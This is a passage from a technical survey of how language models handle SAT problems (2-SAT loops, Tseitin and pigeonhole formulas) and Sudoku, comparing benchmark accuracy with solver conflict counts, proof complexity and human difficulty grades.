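| 50 | 81.7 | 56.7 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 11.7 |
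| 75 | 73.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 76.7 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

The two Phi models fall to zero partly because they reached their output limit. The limit was 16,384 tokens, half that of the other models, and it cut off 15% of Phi-4-reasoning's answers and 31% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's. Cut-off or unreadable answers were scored as wrong. Es-sebbani and colleagues also report how often each model called a loop satisfiable, so wrong verdicts can be separated from missing ones. Averaged over the seven sizes, Phi-4-reasoning-plus was wrong 68% of the time but answered "satisfiable" only 20% of the time. Most of its errors were therefore missing verdicts, which are little evidence of how it reasons on long loops.

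None of GPT-OSS-120B's answers hit the limit, and its error rate (26.4%) equals its rate of false "satisfiable" verdicts. The two rates also nearly match for Llama, OLMo, QwQ and Qwen3-Next. These results can change a lot with a different setup. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) got no readable verdict from GPT-OSS-120B on 78% of another set of formulas.

Wrongly answering "satisfiable" on a random formula suggests that a model did little checking. It is weaker evidence of that on these loops, because a model that overlooks or misreads a single clause is left with a formula that really is satisfiable. If GPT-OSS had a 1% chance of missing or misreading each clause, it would get 61% of 50-clause loops right, 47% of 75-clause loops and 37% of 100-clause loops. It scored 56.7%, 45.0% and 40.0%. For Qwen3-Next, an error rate of 0.35% per clause gives 84%, 77% and 70%, also fairly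 close to its scores. A constant rate does not fit the shorter loops, though. At 1%, GPT-OSS would get 82% of 20-clause loops right, but it got 93.3%. Its error rate per clause seems to rise somewhere between 20 and 50 clauses.

Llama did worst on the shortest loops, where it had the fewest chances to make a mistake, so accumulated mistakes don't explain its scores. It called 88% of all the loops satisfiable, so "satisfiable" seems to have been its default answer.

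Every loop is unsatisfiable, and the benchmark's other main families are all satisfiable, so a model could score well on the loops by learning to recognise a long chain and answer "unsatisfiable" without following it to the end. Testing models on loops with one clause removed would expose this shortcut, as would the paired 2-SAT formulas that Zhang, Chen and Chen used.

### Right verdicts with invalid assignments

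In the equivalence family, some variables are free and every other variable must equal one of the free ones or its negation. Each of these constraints takes two clauses. For example, (not q or not p) and (p or q) make q the opposite of p. A solver can give the free variables any values and then determine each of the others in one step, without ever backtracking. With 50 clauses there are 25 constraints, so a random assignment satisfies the formula about once in 34 million tries.

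The next table gives the percentage of correct verdicts and of valid assignments on these formulas:

| Clauses | GPT-OSS: verdict | Valid assignment | Qwen3-Next: verdict | Valid assignment | Llama: verdict | Valid assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 100.0 | 53.3 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 |
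| 50 | 100.0 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 8.3 | 93.3 | 0.0 |

Llama's assignments were valid no more often than chance, which is about 3% with ten clauses. GPT-OSS clearly did some of the computation needed for the smaller formulas, but at 50 clauses it gave the right verdict every time and a valid assignment in only 8.3% of cases.

That gap doesn't prove that GPT-OSS guessed its verdicts. A model that notices that the clauses pair up into ties, and that no ties conflict, has good grounds for answering "satisfiable" before it writes any assignment. Es-sebbani and colleagues read some of the reasoning traces and found that the models identified the ties when the clauses came in their original order. The models then made mistakes in a long series of easy deductions. If errors on different ties are independent, 8.3% at 25 ties means that GPT-OSS handled each tie correctly about 90% of the time, compared with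 96% in the ten-clause formulas. Inference depth cannot explain this decline, because no deduction in the family is more than one step long. The answer format is also an unlikely cause, since GPT-OSS gave valid assignments for 98.3% of the 50-clause formulas in another family.

The formulas became harder for the models when more variables were free, even with the number of clauses held constant. Extra free variables multiply the number of solutions, but they multiply the number of possible assignments by the same factor, so a guess is no more likely to work. The models had more trouble with many small groups of tied variables than with a few large ones.

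### How far counting signs can go

A rule that permanently sets each variable to its more common sign did fairly well on sparse random 3-SAT formulas. On the 2-SAT problems, its success depends on the formula family. In the loops and the equivalence formulas, every variable appears equally often plain and negated, so the rule has no basis for choosing a value.

Counting signs also solves every formula in the backbone family. Some variables in these formulas are fixed by pairs of clauses such as (x or a) and (x or not a), which together force x to be true. Since x appears twice without negation, counting signs gives it the right value, and a can take either value. The remaining clauses all have the same sign, as in (y or z), so counting works there too. A valid assignment in this family is therefore not evidence that a model searched.

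The bridge family is a better test. It has one group of variables in clauses like (p or p'), another in clauses like (not q or not q'), and a single bridge clause (not p or q) between them. Setting the first group to true and the second to false satisfies everything except the bridge. Changing one variable, such as making the bridge's q true, then satisfies the whole formula. If a variable in the bridge occurs only once in its own group, its positive and negated counts tie, so the counting rule sometimes satisfies the bridge by luck. By a rough estimate, the rule fails on a little over half of these formulas at the benchmark's default settings.

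At 100 clauses, the models did much worse on formulas with a bridge than on those with a backbone. GPT-OSS gave valid assignments for 53.3% of bridge formulas and 83.3% of backbone formulas, Qwen3-Next for 23.3% and 73.3%, and Llama for 1.7% and 50.0%. Sign counting would produce this pattern. But at 20 clauses GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next solved every bridge formula, which sign counting could not have done, so on short formulas they must have detected the conflict and repaired it.

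Es-sebbani and colleagues argue for a majority heuristic because bridge formulas were hardest when about half the clauses were positive and easier when positive or negative clauses dominated. At either end of that range, giving every variable the same value satisfies the whole formula, so a very crude rule would succeed. The dip in accuracy near the middle suggests a majority heuristic, but checking which clause each invalid assignment breaks would test for one more directly. If a model is counting signs, that clause should nearly always be the bridge.

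### Balanced and unbalanced loops

Changing k alters the structure of a loop but not the number of clauses, so it comes closest to varying depth alone. Es-sebbani and colleagues expected unbalanced loops to be harder because one of the two chains is very long, but in their experiment with 75 clauses, balanced loops, whose chains are of similar length, were harder. They suggest that a short chain gives the model an easy part of the proof, while balanced loops require long-range tracking in both directions.

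Faithful search could produce the effect, because a solver may have more to do in a balanced loop than in an unbalanced one, even though both have the same total number of arrows. If the solver starts by trying a value for ℓ1, it follows about 75 arrows wherever the chains meet. If it starts from a random variable, both trial values lead it into the chain that does not contain that variable, so it follows that chain twice. It then follows about 112 arrows on average when the chains are equally long and about 75 when one is very short.

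The effect may also come from the ends of the range. When one chain is a single arrow, from ℓ1 to "not ℓ1", its clause is just the fact "not ℓ1". Propagation can start from that fact and find the contradiction without any trial value. The significant result (p = 0.007) comes from a sweep over seven values of the balance that included both ends. A sweep over three values that left out the ends found no significant effect at 75 clauses (p = 0.27), at any other size or in all sizes pooled. Seven values also make a more sensitive test, so the difference between the sweeps does not establish that the ends cause the effect. Still, it leaves little evidence from the benchmark so far that depth matters when length is fixed.

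### Filler, clause order, repetition and wording

In the slides for their conference talk, Es-sebbani and colleagues argue that failures on 2-SAT reveal a gap in reasoning rather than search, since a solver needs only linear time. Their filler tests suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the amount of text. Adding filler to a core of fixed size lowered accuracy in the equivalence, backbone and bridge families, although filler adds no inference depth. The type of clause also matters, since problems with 20 equivalence clauses and 30 filler clauses were easier than those with 50 equivalence clauses.

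For the loops, accuracy did not change significantly when filler was added or when the loop was lengthened to match. But in the main test the models did about as well on 100-clause loops as on 75-clause ones, so a comparison at those sizes could be expected to show little difference. GPT-OSS's large drop came between 20 and 50 clauses. Testing it on 20-clause loops with 30 filler clauses would show whether the longer loop or the longer text caused the drop. Accuracy would stay near 93% if it was the loop and fall towards 57% if it was the text.

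Clause order affected every family. It affected the loops least, which is a little surprising because the original order lets a model read a loop almost straight through, and Rameshkumar and colleagues found that models were nearly perfect on chains listed in order. Shuffling helped with the equivalence formulas, and Es-sebbani and colleagues think this is because the original order led models to settle on a wrong structure too early. An order effect alone does not show that a model relies on a heuristic, because a model that searches may also make more mistakes when related clauses are far apart.

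The repetition test combined 50 backbone clauses with a copy of them under new names. The result was about as hard for the models as 100 different clauses, and their traces rarely mentioned the repetition. A person who noticed it could solve one half and copy the answer. But a standard solver would also work through both halves, so missing the repetition is a sign of inefficiency more than of guessing.

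The six fixed wordings gave similar results, even though they changed both the names and the setting. Relabelling can matter much more on other problems. Verma found that it sharply changed one model's verdicts on a different kind of formula but hardly affected another's.

Accuracy fell far more, by about 25 points, when Es-sebbani and colleagues had a language model rewrite each clause as two or three sentences of a spy, heist or detective story. They attribute most of this drop to the extra text and the difficulty of extracting the clauses. To check the stories, they had a language model name the two characters or objects in each passage and the state the passage gave for each, and 95.4% of clauses passed at the first attempt. But the check did not test whether the passage kept the "or" between the clause's two statements, so a passage that presented both as facts would pass, although the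 clause requires only that at least one be true.

Reading "or" as "and" makes the conditions stricter, so it can make a satisfiable problem unsatisfiable, but it leaves a contradiction loop unsatisfiable. Story theme mattered less for the loops, which fits this explanation, although Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute this to the more coherent stories that a chain of linked clauses produces. Some of the 25 points may therefore reflect faulty translation. Asking whether both statements had to be true would show how many.

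## Formulas of equal density that are easy or hard to refute

A 2-SAT contradiction always has a short refutation, because a solver only has to follow one loop of implications. With three literals per clause, even the shortest refutation can be too long for any computer to write down, and its length can differ enormously between two formulas with the same clause density. A density sweep like that of Hazra and colleagues cannot isolate this difference, because density and the amount of search required change together in random formulas. Two studies from 2026 tried to separate them with formulas built from graphs.

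### Resolution, proof length and proof width

Resolution merges two clauses by cancelling a variable. For example, it derives (y or z) from (x or y) and (not x or z). A resolution refutation starts from the formula's clauses and repeats this step until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

*On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Nordström, 2015) describes two measures of such a proof. Its length is the number of clauses in it, including the original ones, and its width is the number of literals in its longest clause. The formula (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or z), (not x or not z) has a refutation of length 7 and width 2, made up of the four original clauses and three derived ones, which are "x", "not x" and the empty clause.

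A narrow refutation, one whose clauses all have few literals, cannot be very long. With 60 variables there are only about 281,000 different clauses of up to three literals, so a refutation that uses only these clauses needs at most about that many lines. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson proved a kind of converse in 2001. If a formula has short clauses, but every refutation of it contains a clause whose width (its number of literals) grows in proportion to the formula's size, then the length of the shortest refutation grows exponentially.

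Proof length matters for solvers because most modern ones use resolution to derive the clause they learn from each conflict. The record of a run on an unsatisfiable formula therefore contains a resolution refutation, and apart from some preprocessing tricks, the solver cannot finish in fewer steps than the shortest refutation takes. It may need far more. Nordström describes some very regular formulas that have short refutations but are extremely hard for solvers with default settings, even at small sizes. The same solver solves them quickly if it chooses variables in a better order. The conflict count is therefore only a rough guide to proof length.

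### Pigeonhole formulas

The pigeonhole formulas state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing. For four pigeons and three holes, the variable p12 stands for "pigeon 1 is in hole 2". Each pigeon has a clause such as (p11 or p12 or p13). Each pair of pigeons has a clause for each hole, such as (not p11 or not p21). The formula has 22 clauses and 12 variables.

Four pigeons obviously cannot fit into three holes if each needs its own, but Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution refutation of this kind of problem grows exponentially with the number of holes. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) explains that the argument has to reduce n + 1 pigeons in n holes to n pigeons in n − 1 holes, and so on down. Clauses are clumsy at expressing facts about numbers because a clause can state only that at least one of its literals is true, so every refutation needs extremely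 long clauses.

### Tseitin formulas

A Tseitin formula hides a contradiction about odd and even numbers. Each edge of a graph is a variable, worth 1 if true and 0 if false. Each point has a label that requires the number of true edges meeting there to be odd (1) or even (0). Take a triangle with edges a, b and c and the labels 1, 0 and 0:

a + b = 1
b + c = 0
c + a = 0

The arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. Adding the three left sides gives 2a + 2b + 2c, which is 0, but adding the right sides gives 1, so the equations contradict each other. Any graph whose labels have an odd sum gives the same contradiction, because each edge has two ends and its variable therefore appears twice in the sum.

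Written as clauses, a + b = 1 becomes (a or b) and (not a or not b), while b + c = 0 becomes (b or not c) and (not b or c). The triangle's six clauses form a 2-SAT loop in which a implies c, then b, then "not a", and "not a" implies b, then c, then a again.

A graph with three edges at every point gives a 3-SAT formula. The equation x + y + z = 1 takes four clauses, one for each combination of values that it forbids:

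(x or y or z), (x or not y or not z), (not x or y or not z), (not x or not y or z)

A graph with V points gives a formula with 1.5V variables and 4V clauses, so a tester can rewire the graph and the density will stay at about 2.67 clauses per variable.

### How the graph sets the length of the refutation

Rewiring can greatly change the length of the refutation. When a solver adds the equations for a group of points, the edges inside the group cancel and only the edges that leave it remain. If k edges leave, the sum is a parity equation on k variables, and expressing it takes 2^(k−1) clauses of k literals each. That is 4 clauses for three edges, 512 for ten and 524,288 for twenty.

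A ladder consists of two long rails joined by rungs. A proof can work along it one point at a time, with at most three edges leading from the finished part to the rest, so the clauses stay narrow and the proof grows in proportion to the ladder's length. In an expander, the number of edges leaving any group of up to half the points is at least a fixed fraction of the number of points in the group. A proof that combines all the equations has to pass through medium-sized groups, which have many edges leaving them, so it needs wide clauses. Urquhart proved in 1987 that Tseitin formulas on expanders need exponentially long resolution refutations.

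*Characterizing Tseitin-formulas with short regular resolution refutations* (2021) gives an exact condition for short refutations in regular resolution, a restricted form of resolution that never cancels the same variable twice along one path through the proof. When the number of edges per point has a fixed limit, polynomial-size refutations exist if and only if the graph's treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of its size. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and a ladder of any length has treewidth 2.

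Reasoning by parity avoids the difficulty because it keeps each sum as one equation instead of expanding it into clauses. The program described in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) groups the clauses by the variables they contain, finds the parity equations each group implies, and combines them by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to cancel variables. CryptoMiniSat, a solver designed for such problems, also recovers parity equations from clauses and combines them the same way.

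A model that reasoned by parity would therefore find expanders and ladders about equally easy. Once it had recognised the graph, it would only have to check whether the number of points labelled 1 is odd. A model that instead split the problem into cases and backtracked, as most solvers do, should do worse on expanders.

### Matching the number of clauses

In *Beyond Clause Count*, Jiang and Cai (2026) tested models on Tseitin formulas from families with different structures but matched numbers of clauses. They included implication chains and random 3-SAT formulas for comparison. Some Tseitin families were still much harder for the models than others, so the number of clauses alone does not determine difficulty.

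They also found that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias toward one verdict, like the one Sourav and Balwani found in Llama models.

Proof length may explain the differences between the Tseitin families, but Verma points out that the number of variables, text length and clause width also varied. Longer texts or wider clauses could make a family harder even for a model that never attempts a refutation.

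### Matching density and clause width

Verma removed most of these differences by comparing Tseitin formulas on ladders with those on random graphs that have three edges at every vertex. Such random graphs are very likely to be expanders, though Verma did not check each one. Both kinds of formula have at most three literals per clause.

The match is close but not exact. The four corners of a ladder have only two edges each, so a ladder formula has eight fewer clauses than an expander formula with the same number of points, and eight of its clauses have only two literals. At the smallest size, a ladder has 24 clauses on 10 variables and an expander has 32 clauses on 12. These differences should make ladders slightly easier, as proof length also predicts.

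To confirm that the formulas differ in difficulty for a solver, Verma ran Glucose, a clause-learning solver. The table gives its median number of conflicts, with unsatisfiable random formulas of density 6 for comparison:

| Variables (approximate) | Expander | Ladder | Random, density 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 18 | 68.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 11 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 16.5 |
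| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 25.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 43.5 |

At about 60 variables, Glucose's mean number of conflicts was 51 times as high on expanders as on ladders. Expanders were also harder for five other solvers, with ratios from 32 to 227 at that size. The random formulas were the easiest unsatisfiable ones at nearly every size, although they are more than twice as dense as the expander formulas.

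### Accuracy on expanders and ladders

Verma then gave formulas of 12 to 30 variables to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, none of which is a reasoning model. The prompt presented each formula as lists of numbers and asked for a verdict only. There were 60 formulas in each of the four families below, and a missing verdict counted as wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts:

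| Family | Correct verdict | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, density 3 | Satisfiable | 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Expander | Unsatisfiable | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder | Unsatisfiable | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, density 6 | Unsatisfiable | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Ladder minus expander | | +20 | −32 | +17 |

Pooled over the three models, accuracy was 1.7 points higher on ladders, which is well within chance (p = 0.74), because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Llama 4 did worse on ladders by a margin too large to be chance (p < 0.001), even though ladders have shorter proofs and small advantages in size and clause width. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the models were right slightly more often when Glucose had met more conflicts (a correlation of +0.15). A reasoner that worked like a solver would show a negative correlation.

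Clause density does not explain the verdicts any better. Llama 4 called practically all the random formulas satisfiable, whether their density was 3 or 6. It answered "unsatisfiable" only on more structured formulas, so something about their appearance probably influenced it. But the test contained no satisfiable Tseitin formulas, so the results cannot show whether Llama 4 was better at refuting expander formulas or just more inclined to call them unsatisfiable. Changing the label of one point in each formula would provide satisfiable ones for comparison, because the labels would then add up to an even number. The graph, the density and the length of every clause would stay the same.

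These results show that difficulty for a solver does not necessarily measure difficulty for a language model. The same one of two formula families was harder for six solvers, but the harder family varied across three models. Before using conflict counts as a difficulty scale for models, a researcher would need to show that the models' errors rise with those counts.

Proof length may still matter to a model that searches. The 51-fold gap is at 60 variables, but at 12 to 24 variables Glucose met only about three and a half times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders. Even that gap would expose some searchers. If a reasoner had a 99% chance of getting past each conflict without a mistake, and one mistake spoiled the answer, it would succeed on 72% of ladder formulas and 32% of expander formulas at the 24-variable medians. At 99.9%, however, the figures would be 97% and 89%, and 60 formulas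 per family could easily fail to show the difference.

A more basic limit is that these models could hardly have written out a search. Llama 3.3's median answer on an expander formula was 555 tokens, or about five tokens for each of the 113 conflicts that Glucose typically encountered at 24 variables. The answers were long enough for a parity argument, but a model that used one reliably would not get 82% of the expander formulas wrong. The experiment therefore tested whether proof length affects the verdicts of models that were mostly not constructing proofs.

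Verma also notes that the graph's shape determines which variables occur together in the text. Rewiring the graph changes both the proof length and these patterns, so either could have explained even a consistent gap in the predicted direction.

### Relabelled pigeonhole formulas

Relabelling a formula does not change the length of its shortest refutation. Verma took the pigeonhole formulas for three to seven holes in their standard order, made 15 relabelled versions of each, and shuffled the literals within each clause. Clause order also affected accuracy in the 2-SAT tests of Es-sebbani and colleagues, but Verma's test changed the variable names as well.

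Llama 3.3 called all five standard formulas unsatisfiable, including the largest, on which Glucose met about 7,100 conflicts. It got only 5 of the 75 relabelled versions right. Accuracy fell by 87 to 100 points on each formula, and by 93 on average. On the standard formulas, Llama 3.3 must have relied on the names or the order. It may have recognised a common textbook formula, and it seems to have gone back to answering "satisfiable" when the formula no longer looked familiar.

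A counting argument would still work after the relabelling. The pigeons' clauses are the only ones without negations, so four such clauses of three literals each still indicate four pigeons and three holes. Shuffling makes it harder to check that the other clauses prevent any two pigeons from sharing a hole, so a careful reasoner might lose some accuracy, but its accuracy should not fall to 7%, which is far below that of coin flips.

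Llama 4 showed no such drop, because it got none of the standard formulas right. It got 5 of the 15 relabelled versions of the smallest formula right and none of the others. Relabelling can hardly lower the score of a model that nearly always answers "satisfiable", so the lack of a drop is not evidence that Llama 4 understood the formulas.

Verma also tested satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 19% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random formulas of the same size and density. Llama 4's error rates on the two kinds of formula differed by only 2 points. The resemblance evidently influenced Llama 3.3, but the model still judged about four-fifths of the lookalikes correctly, so it did not treat every formula of this form as a contradiction.

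### Token spending by a reasoning model

A model that reasons by cases might write more when a formula has a longer refutation, even if its final verdicts are poor. Verma tested this on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model with 550 billion parameters. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs gave too few readable verdicts to include.

With a limit of 16,384 tokens, Nemotron wrote a median of 8,385 tokens on expander formulas and 9,998 on ladder formulas, the opposite of what the solver's work predicts. The difference is probably not chance (p = 0.023 after correction for testing at two limits). The medians exclude answers that reached the limit or gave no verdict. These exclusions are unlikely to explain the higher median for ladders, because they removed more ladder formulas (12 of 60) than expander formulas (7 of 60).

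With larger formulas and a limit of 32,768 tokens, the order changed, and Nemotron wrote more on expanders (a median of 19,976 tokens) than on ladders (17,889). Only 24 usable answers remained for each family, and a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

The solver's work did not predict output length within the expander family either. At the lower limit, Nemotron wrote more on formulas with more conflicts (a correlation of 0.33), but the correlation fell to −0.01 once Verma controlled for the number of clauses. Longer formulas cause more conflicts and also take longer to reread.

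Nemotron used the most tokens on the unsatisfiable random formulas, which are the easiest for Glucose. Under the lower token limit, all 28 of its usable answers on these formulas reached that limit, and only about 4% were right. High density shortens Glucose's search, but it gives a model that works in writing more than twice as many clauses per variable to read and check. Nemotron may therefore have searched in some form and run out of tokens because of the amount of text.

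These figures show that the number of tokens Nemotron used did not track the number of conflicts Glucose encountered. Showing that Nemotron used its tokens badly would require running it on each formula at several levels of effort and comparing the accuracy. The figures are also consistent with parity reasoning, which takes about as many steps on a ladder as on an expander.

### Models that had to write the refutation

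A model that defaults to one answer can give the right verdict by luck, so requiring a proof is a stronger test. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) required proofs for 300 logical problems, including 60 Tseitin problems, 30 pigeonhole problems with an extra layer of resting places, and 70 subset-cardinality problems. The conclusion follows from the premises in every problem, so a model gets no credit for just answering "yes".

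Each step of a proof states a conclusion and lists up to five earlier statements from which it follows, and a SAT solver checks the inference. The limit of five prevents a model from listing all the premises and declaring the problem solved. A proof can also make a temporary assumption and work out its consequences. The checker repairs small slips in notation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid proofs for 72% of the problems, GPT-5.2 for 53%, Grok 4 for 48%, Claude Opus 4.5 for 44% and GPT-4o for 1%. Stronger models have since replaced all of these models. The best models did very well on implication chains and well on graph-colouring problems, but much worse on Tseitin, pigeonhole and subset-cardinality problems. No model reached 40% on subset cardinality. Problem size does not explain the difference, because several of the easier families contain larger problems.

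In a subset-cardinality problem, at least half of the edges at each point on the left of a network must be selected, and at most half at each point on the right. In a small example from Arkoudas and Batzoglou, each of the four points on the left must have at least one selected edge, and each of the three on the right can have at most one. The formulas contradict each other because the left side requires at least four selected edges and the right side permits at most three, but neither total appears in any individual formula.

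Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that language models, like resolution, are good at finding local contradictions and bad at finding contradictions that appear only when many conditions are added up. The comparison is useful, but long resolution proofs cannot be the obstacle here, because the two chose problems with known refutations of fewer than 300 resolution steps, and most have fewer than 150. Models can also use parity reasoning, combining the four clauses for a point into one formula with "if and only if" and then adding two such formulas in a single step. A Tseitin proof would then need only a few steps per point on any graph. The models that failed apparently either did not find this argument or could not carry it out.

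The overall scores also imply that Gemini 3.1 could often handle such problems. It scored 72% overall but below 40% on the 70 subset-cardinality problems, so it solved at most 27 of them. Even if it solved 27 and every problem in the easier families, it must have proved at least 53 of the 95 Tseitin, pigeonhole and counting problems.

In more than a dozen of the 70 graph-colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 identified the formulas as graph colouring, although the premises contained only numbered variables. In one, it found four points that are all joined to one another and wrote out a case analysis proving that three colours are not enough for them. This differs from Llama 3.3's success on the standard pigeonhole formulas because Gemini 3.1 had to recover the graph from the logic and then justify every step.

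### Errors that the models could recognise

Many of the failed proofs contained elementary mistakes. For example, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from (A16 or A15). Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step from each faulty proof by nine leading models and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. In all 928 cases the model answered no and gave a suitable counterexample, so it was not answering "no" by default. They conclude that the demands of writing a long proof make models lose track of basic logical knowledge.

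The distribution of the errors suggests another explanation for some models. Gemini 3.1 made at least 1,046 logical errors over the 300 problems, concentrated in 61 proofs with an average of about 17 each. If the errors had been independent and spread evenly, at about 3.5 per proof, only about 3% of the proofs would have been free of them. Harder problems need longer proofs, which offer more chances for error, but length alone is unlikely to explain so sharp a division. Gemini 3.1 seems either to have found a working argument or to have kept writing without one, asserting steps that did not follow.

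GPT-5.2's errors look more like ordinary slips. It made 138 errors in 58 faulty proofs, about 2.4 per proof. If errors occurred independently at its rate of 0.9% per line, about 64% of 50-line proofs would have none. Correcting a single invalid step might fix many of GPT-5.2's proofs, while most of Gemini 3.1's failed proofs would need a new argument.

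## Sudoku graded by backtracking and solving technique

Conflict counts ranked Tseitin formulas by difficulty for SAT solvers, but not for the language models Verma tested. Sudoku has several competing difficulty grades, which researchers can check against the solving times of thousands of people. Researchers have built a small neural network that solves many very hard Sudoku puzzles without writing out any steps, but disagree about whether it searches or guesses.

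### Four grades for one position

Suppose that four empty cells in a Sudoku form a rectangle, and that the rules leave two possible digits for each:

| | Column 1 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 |
| Row 5 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |

Suppose also that no cell in the puzzle is forced yet, and that filling in row 5, column 5 lets a solver finish with simple steps. If this cell held 3, row 1, column 5 would have to hold 1, and row 5, column 1 would have to hold 2. Row 1, column 1 would then have no digit left, so row 5, column 5 must hold 4. Sudoku players call this pattern an XY-wing.

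Sudoku Explainer, a rating program, grades a puzzle by the hardest technique it needs. Pelánek (2014), in *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles*, lists the program's eight simplest techniques. The easiest, rated 1.2, is the hidden single, where a row, column or box has only one place left for a digit. The naked single, where only one digit fits in a cell, is rated 2.3. The XY-wing is not on the list, so its rating is above 2.8, the highest of the eight. A puzzle whose hardest technique is the XY-wing gets the same grade whether it needs one XY-wing or ten.

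A puzzle can also be graded by the number of backtracks, but this number depends on the solver. A solver that tries 3 first in row 5, column 5 reaches one dead end, while one that tries 4 first reaches none. A solver that uses the XY-wing also reaches none, because it never has to guess.

*Difficult Sudoku Puzzles Created by Replica Exchange Monte Carlo Method* (Watanabe, 2013) defines depth as the fewest guesses on any route to the solution. A solver who guesses correctly needs only one guess here, so the depth is 1. Berthier's trial-and-error depth, the fewest levels of nested trials, is also 1.

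These two measures differ when a puzzle contains two such rectangles that don't affect each other. Watanabe's depth becomes 2, because the solver needs two correct guesses to reach the solution. The trial-and-error depth stays at 1, because a solver can assume 3 in the first rectangle, find the contradiction and drop the assumption before starting on the second.

Watanabe used a computer to create a puzzle of depth 10, compared with 8 for a famously hard 2012 puzzle by Arto Inkala. Confirming that the new puzzle had only one solution took about 100,000 recursive calls, 44 times as many as for Inkala's. Watanabe then noted that the puzzle was easy to solve by hand and that the definition of difficulty was inappropriate. A likely reason is that the solver used only naked singles, so it would have had to guess wherever a person would notice a hidden single, the technique that Sudoku Explainer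 rates as easiest.

### Which grades match human solving times

Pelánek compared such grades with average solving times on two websites, using 1,089 puzzles from one and 731 from the other. On average, 131 people had solved each puzzle on the first site and about 1,300 on the second. The table gives the correlation between each grade and the solving times, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none:

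| Grade | fed-sudoku.eu | sudoku.org.uk |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking steps | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Number of digits given at the start | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Dependency | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Refutation sum | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Hardest technique (Sudoku Explainer) | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Four technique-based grades combined | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Backtracking predicted solving times less well than the number of given digits did. Pelánek's 4×4 example with the rows 1 · · ·, · · 1 ·, 4 · 3 · and · 3 · · suggests why. A person can fill every blank using singles. A program that goes through the blanks row by row, trying the smallest digit first, hits two dead ends. It puts a 2 in the first blank, where the answer is 4, and finds the mistake only in the third row. The program backtracks because it fills cells in an order that people don't use.

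Pelánek's refutation sum comes from a simulated solver that uses only the two kinds of single. When the solver is stuck, it counts the simple steps needed to disprove every wrong digit in each empty cell, then fills the cell with the lowest total. In the rectangle above, disproving the 3 takes only a few steps. The refutation sum does almost as well as Sudoku Explainer's list of more than 20 techniques, which suggests that many advanced techniques may be shortcuts for short trials.

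The dependency grade counts how many cells a solver could fill by singles at each of the first 20 to 30 steps. Puzzles with few such openings took people longer, even when singles alone could solve them. Two puzzles can therefore need the same techniques and number of steps, but in one the solver must take those steps in a nearly fixed order.

The low correlations for backtracking come from a plain search program, so results from a solver with stronger propagation might correlate better with human times. These figures don't show which grade would better predict a language model's errors.

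### Sudoku-Extreme and Sudoku-Bench

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) compares Sudoku test sets by counting backtracks with tdoku, a solver that uses propositional logic to reduce guessing. The paper's own collection, Sudoku-Extreme, averages 22 backtracks per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a set of handmade puzzles.

The sources of Sudoku-Extreme contain about 1.1 million easier puzzles and 3.1 million that Sudoku enthusiasts regard as exceptionally hard. If the easier ones need almost no backtracking and the average of 22 backtracks is for all the puzzles together, the hard ones average about 30. Earlier studies mostly used a collection whose puzzles can all be solved with elementary techniques. Puzzles with 17 given digits, the fewest that can guarantee a unique solution, look harder but tend to have direct solutions too.

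An average of 0.45 means that at least 55% of the puzzles needed no backtracking, since each count is a whole number. A model's results on those puzzles are therefore not evidence of whether it can manage nested guesses. But a puzzle with a low count can still be hard, because the solver may immediately apply a deduction that a person or a language model has to discover.

This matters most for variant puzzles, which add rules to ordinary Sudoku. Suppose a variant requires three cells in one column to add up to 6. Those cells must hold 1, 2 and 3 in some order, so no other cell in the column can hold those digits. A solver with the sum rule built in makes this deduction without guessing, so its backtrack count stays at zero. A language model must read the rule, work out what it implies and combine it with the other rules. Many variants also have too few given digits to determine a unique solution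 under the ordinary rules alone. A solver for ordinary Sudoku can't grade those puzzles, so tdoku's 0.45 presumably describes only ordinary ones.

### A small network that refines a whole grid

Wang and colleagues built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) to solve such puzzles without written steps. With 27 million parameters, it is far smaller than a language model. It has two modules that repeatedly update an internal state. The low-level module updates its part of the state several times for each update by the high-level module. After a fixed number of these cycles, called a segment, HRM outputs a digit for each of the 81 cells, all at once. It can then run another segment from that state, up to 16 segments in all.

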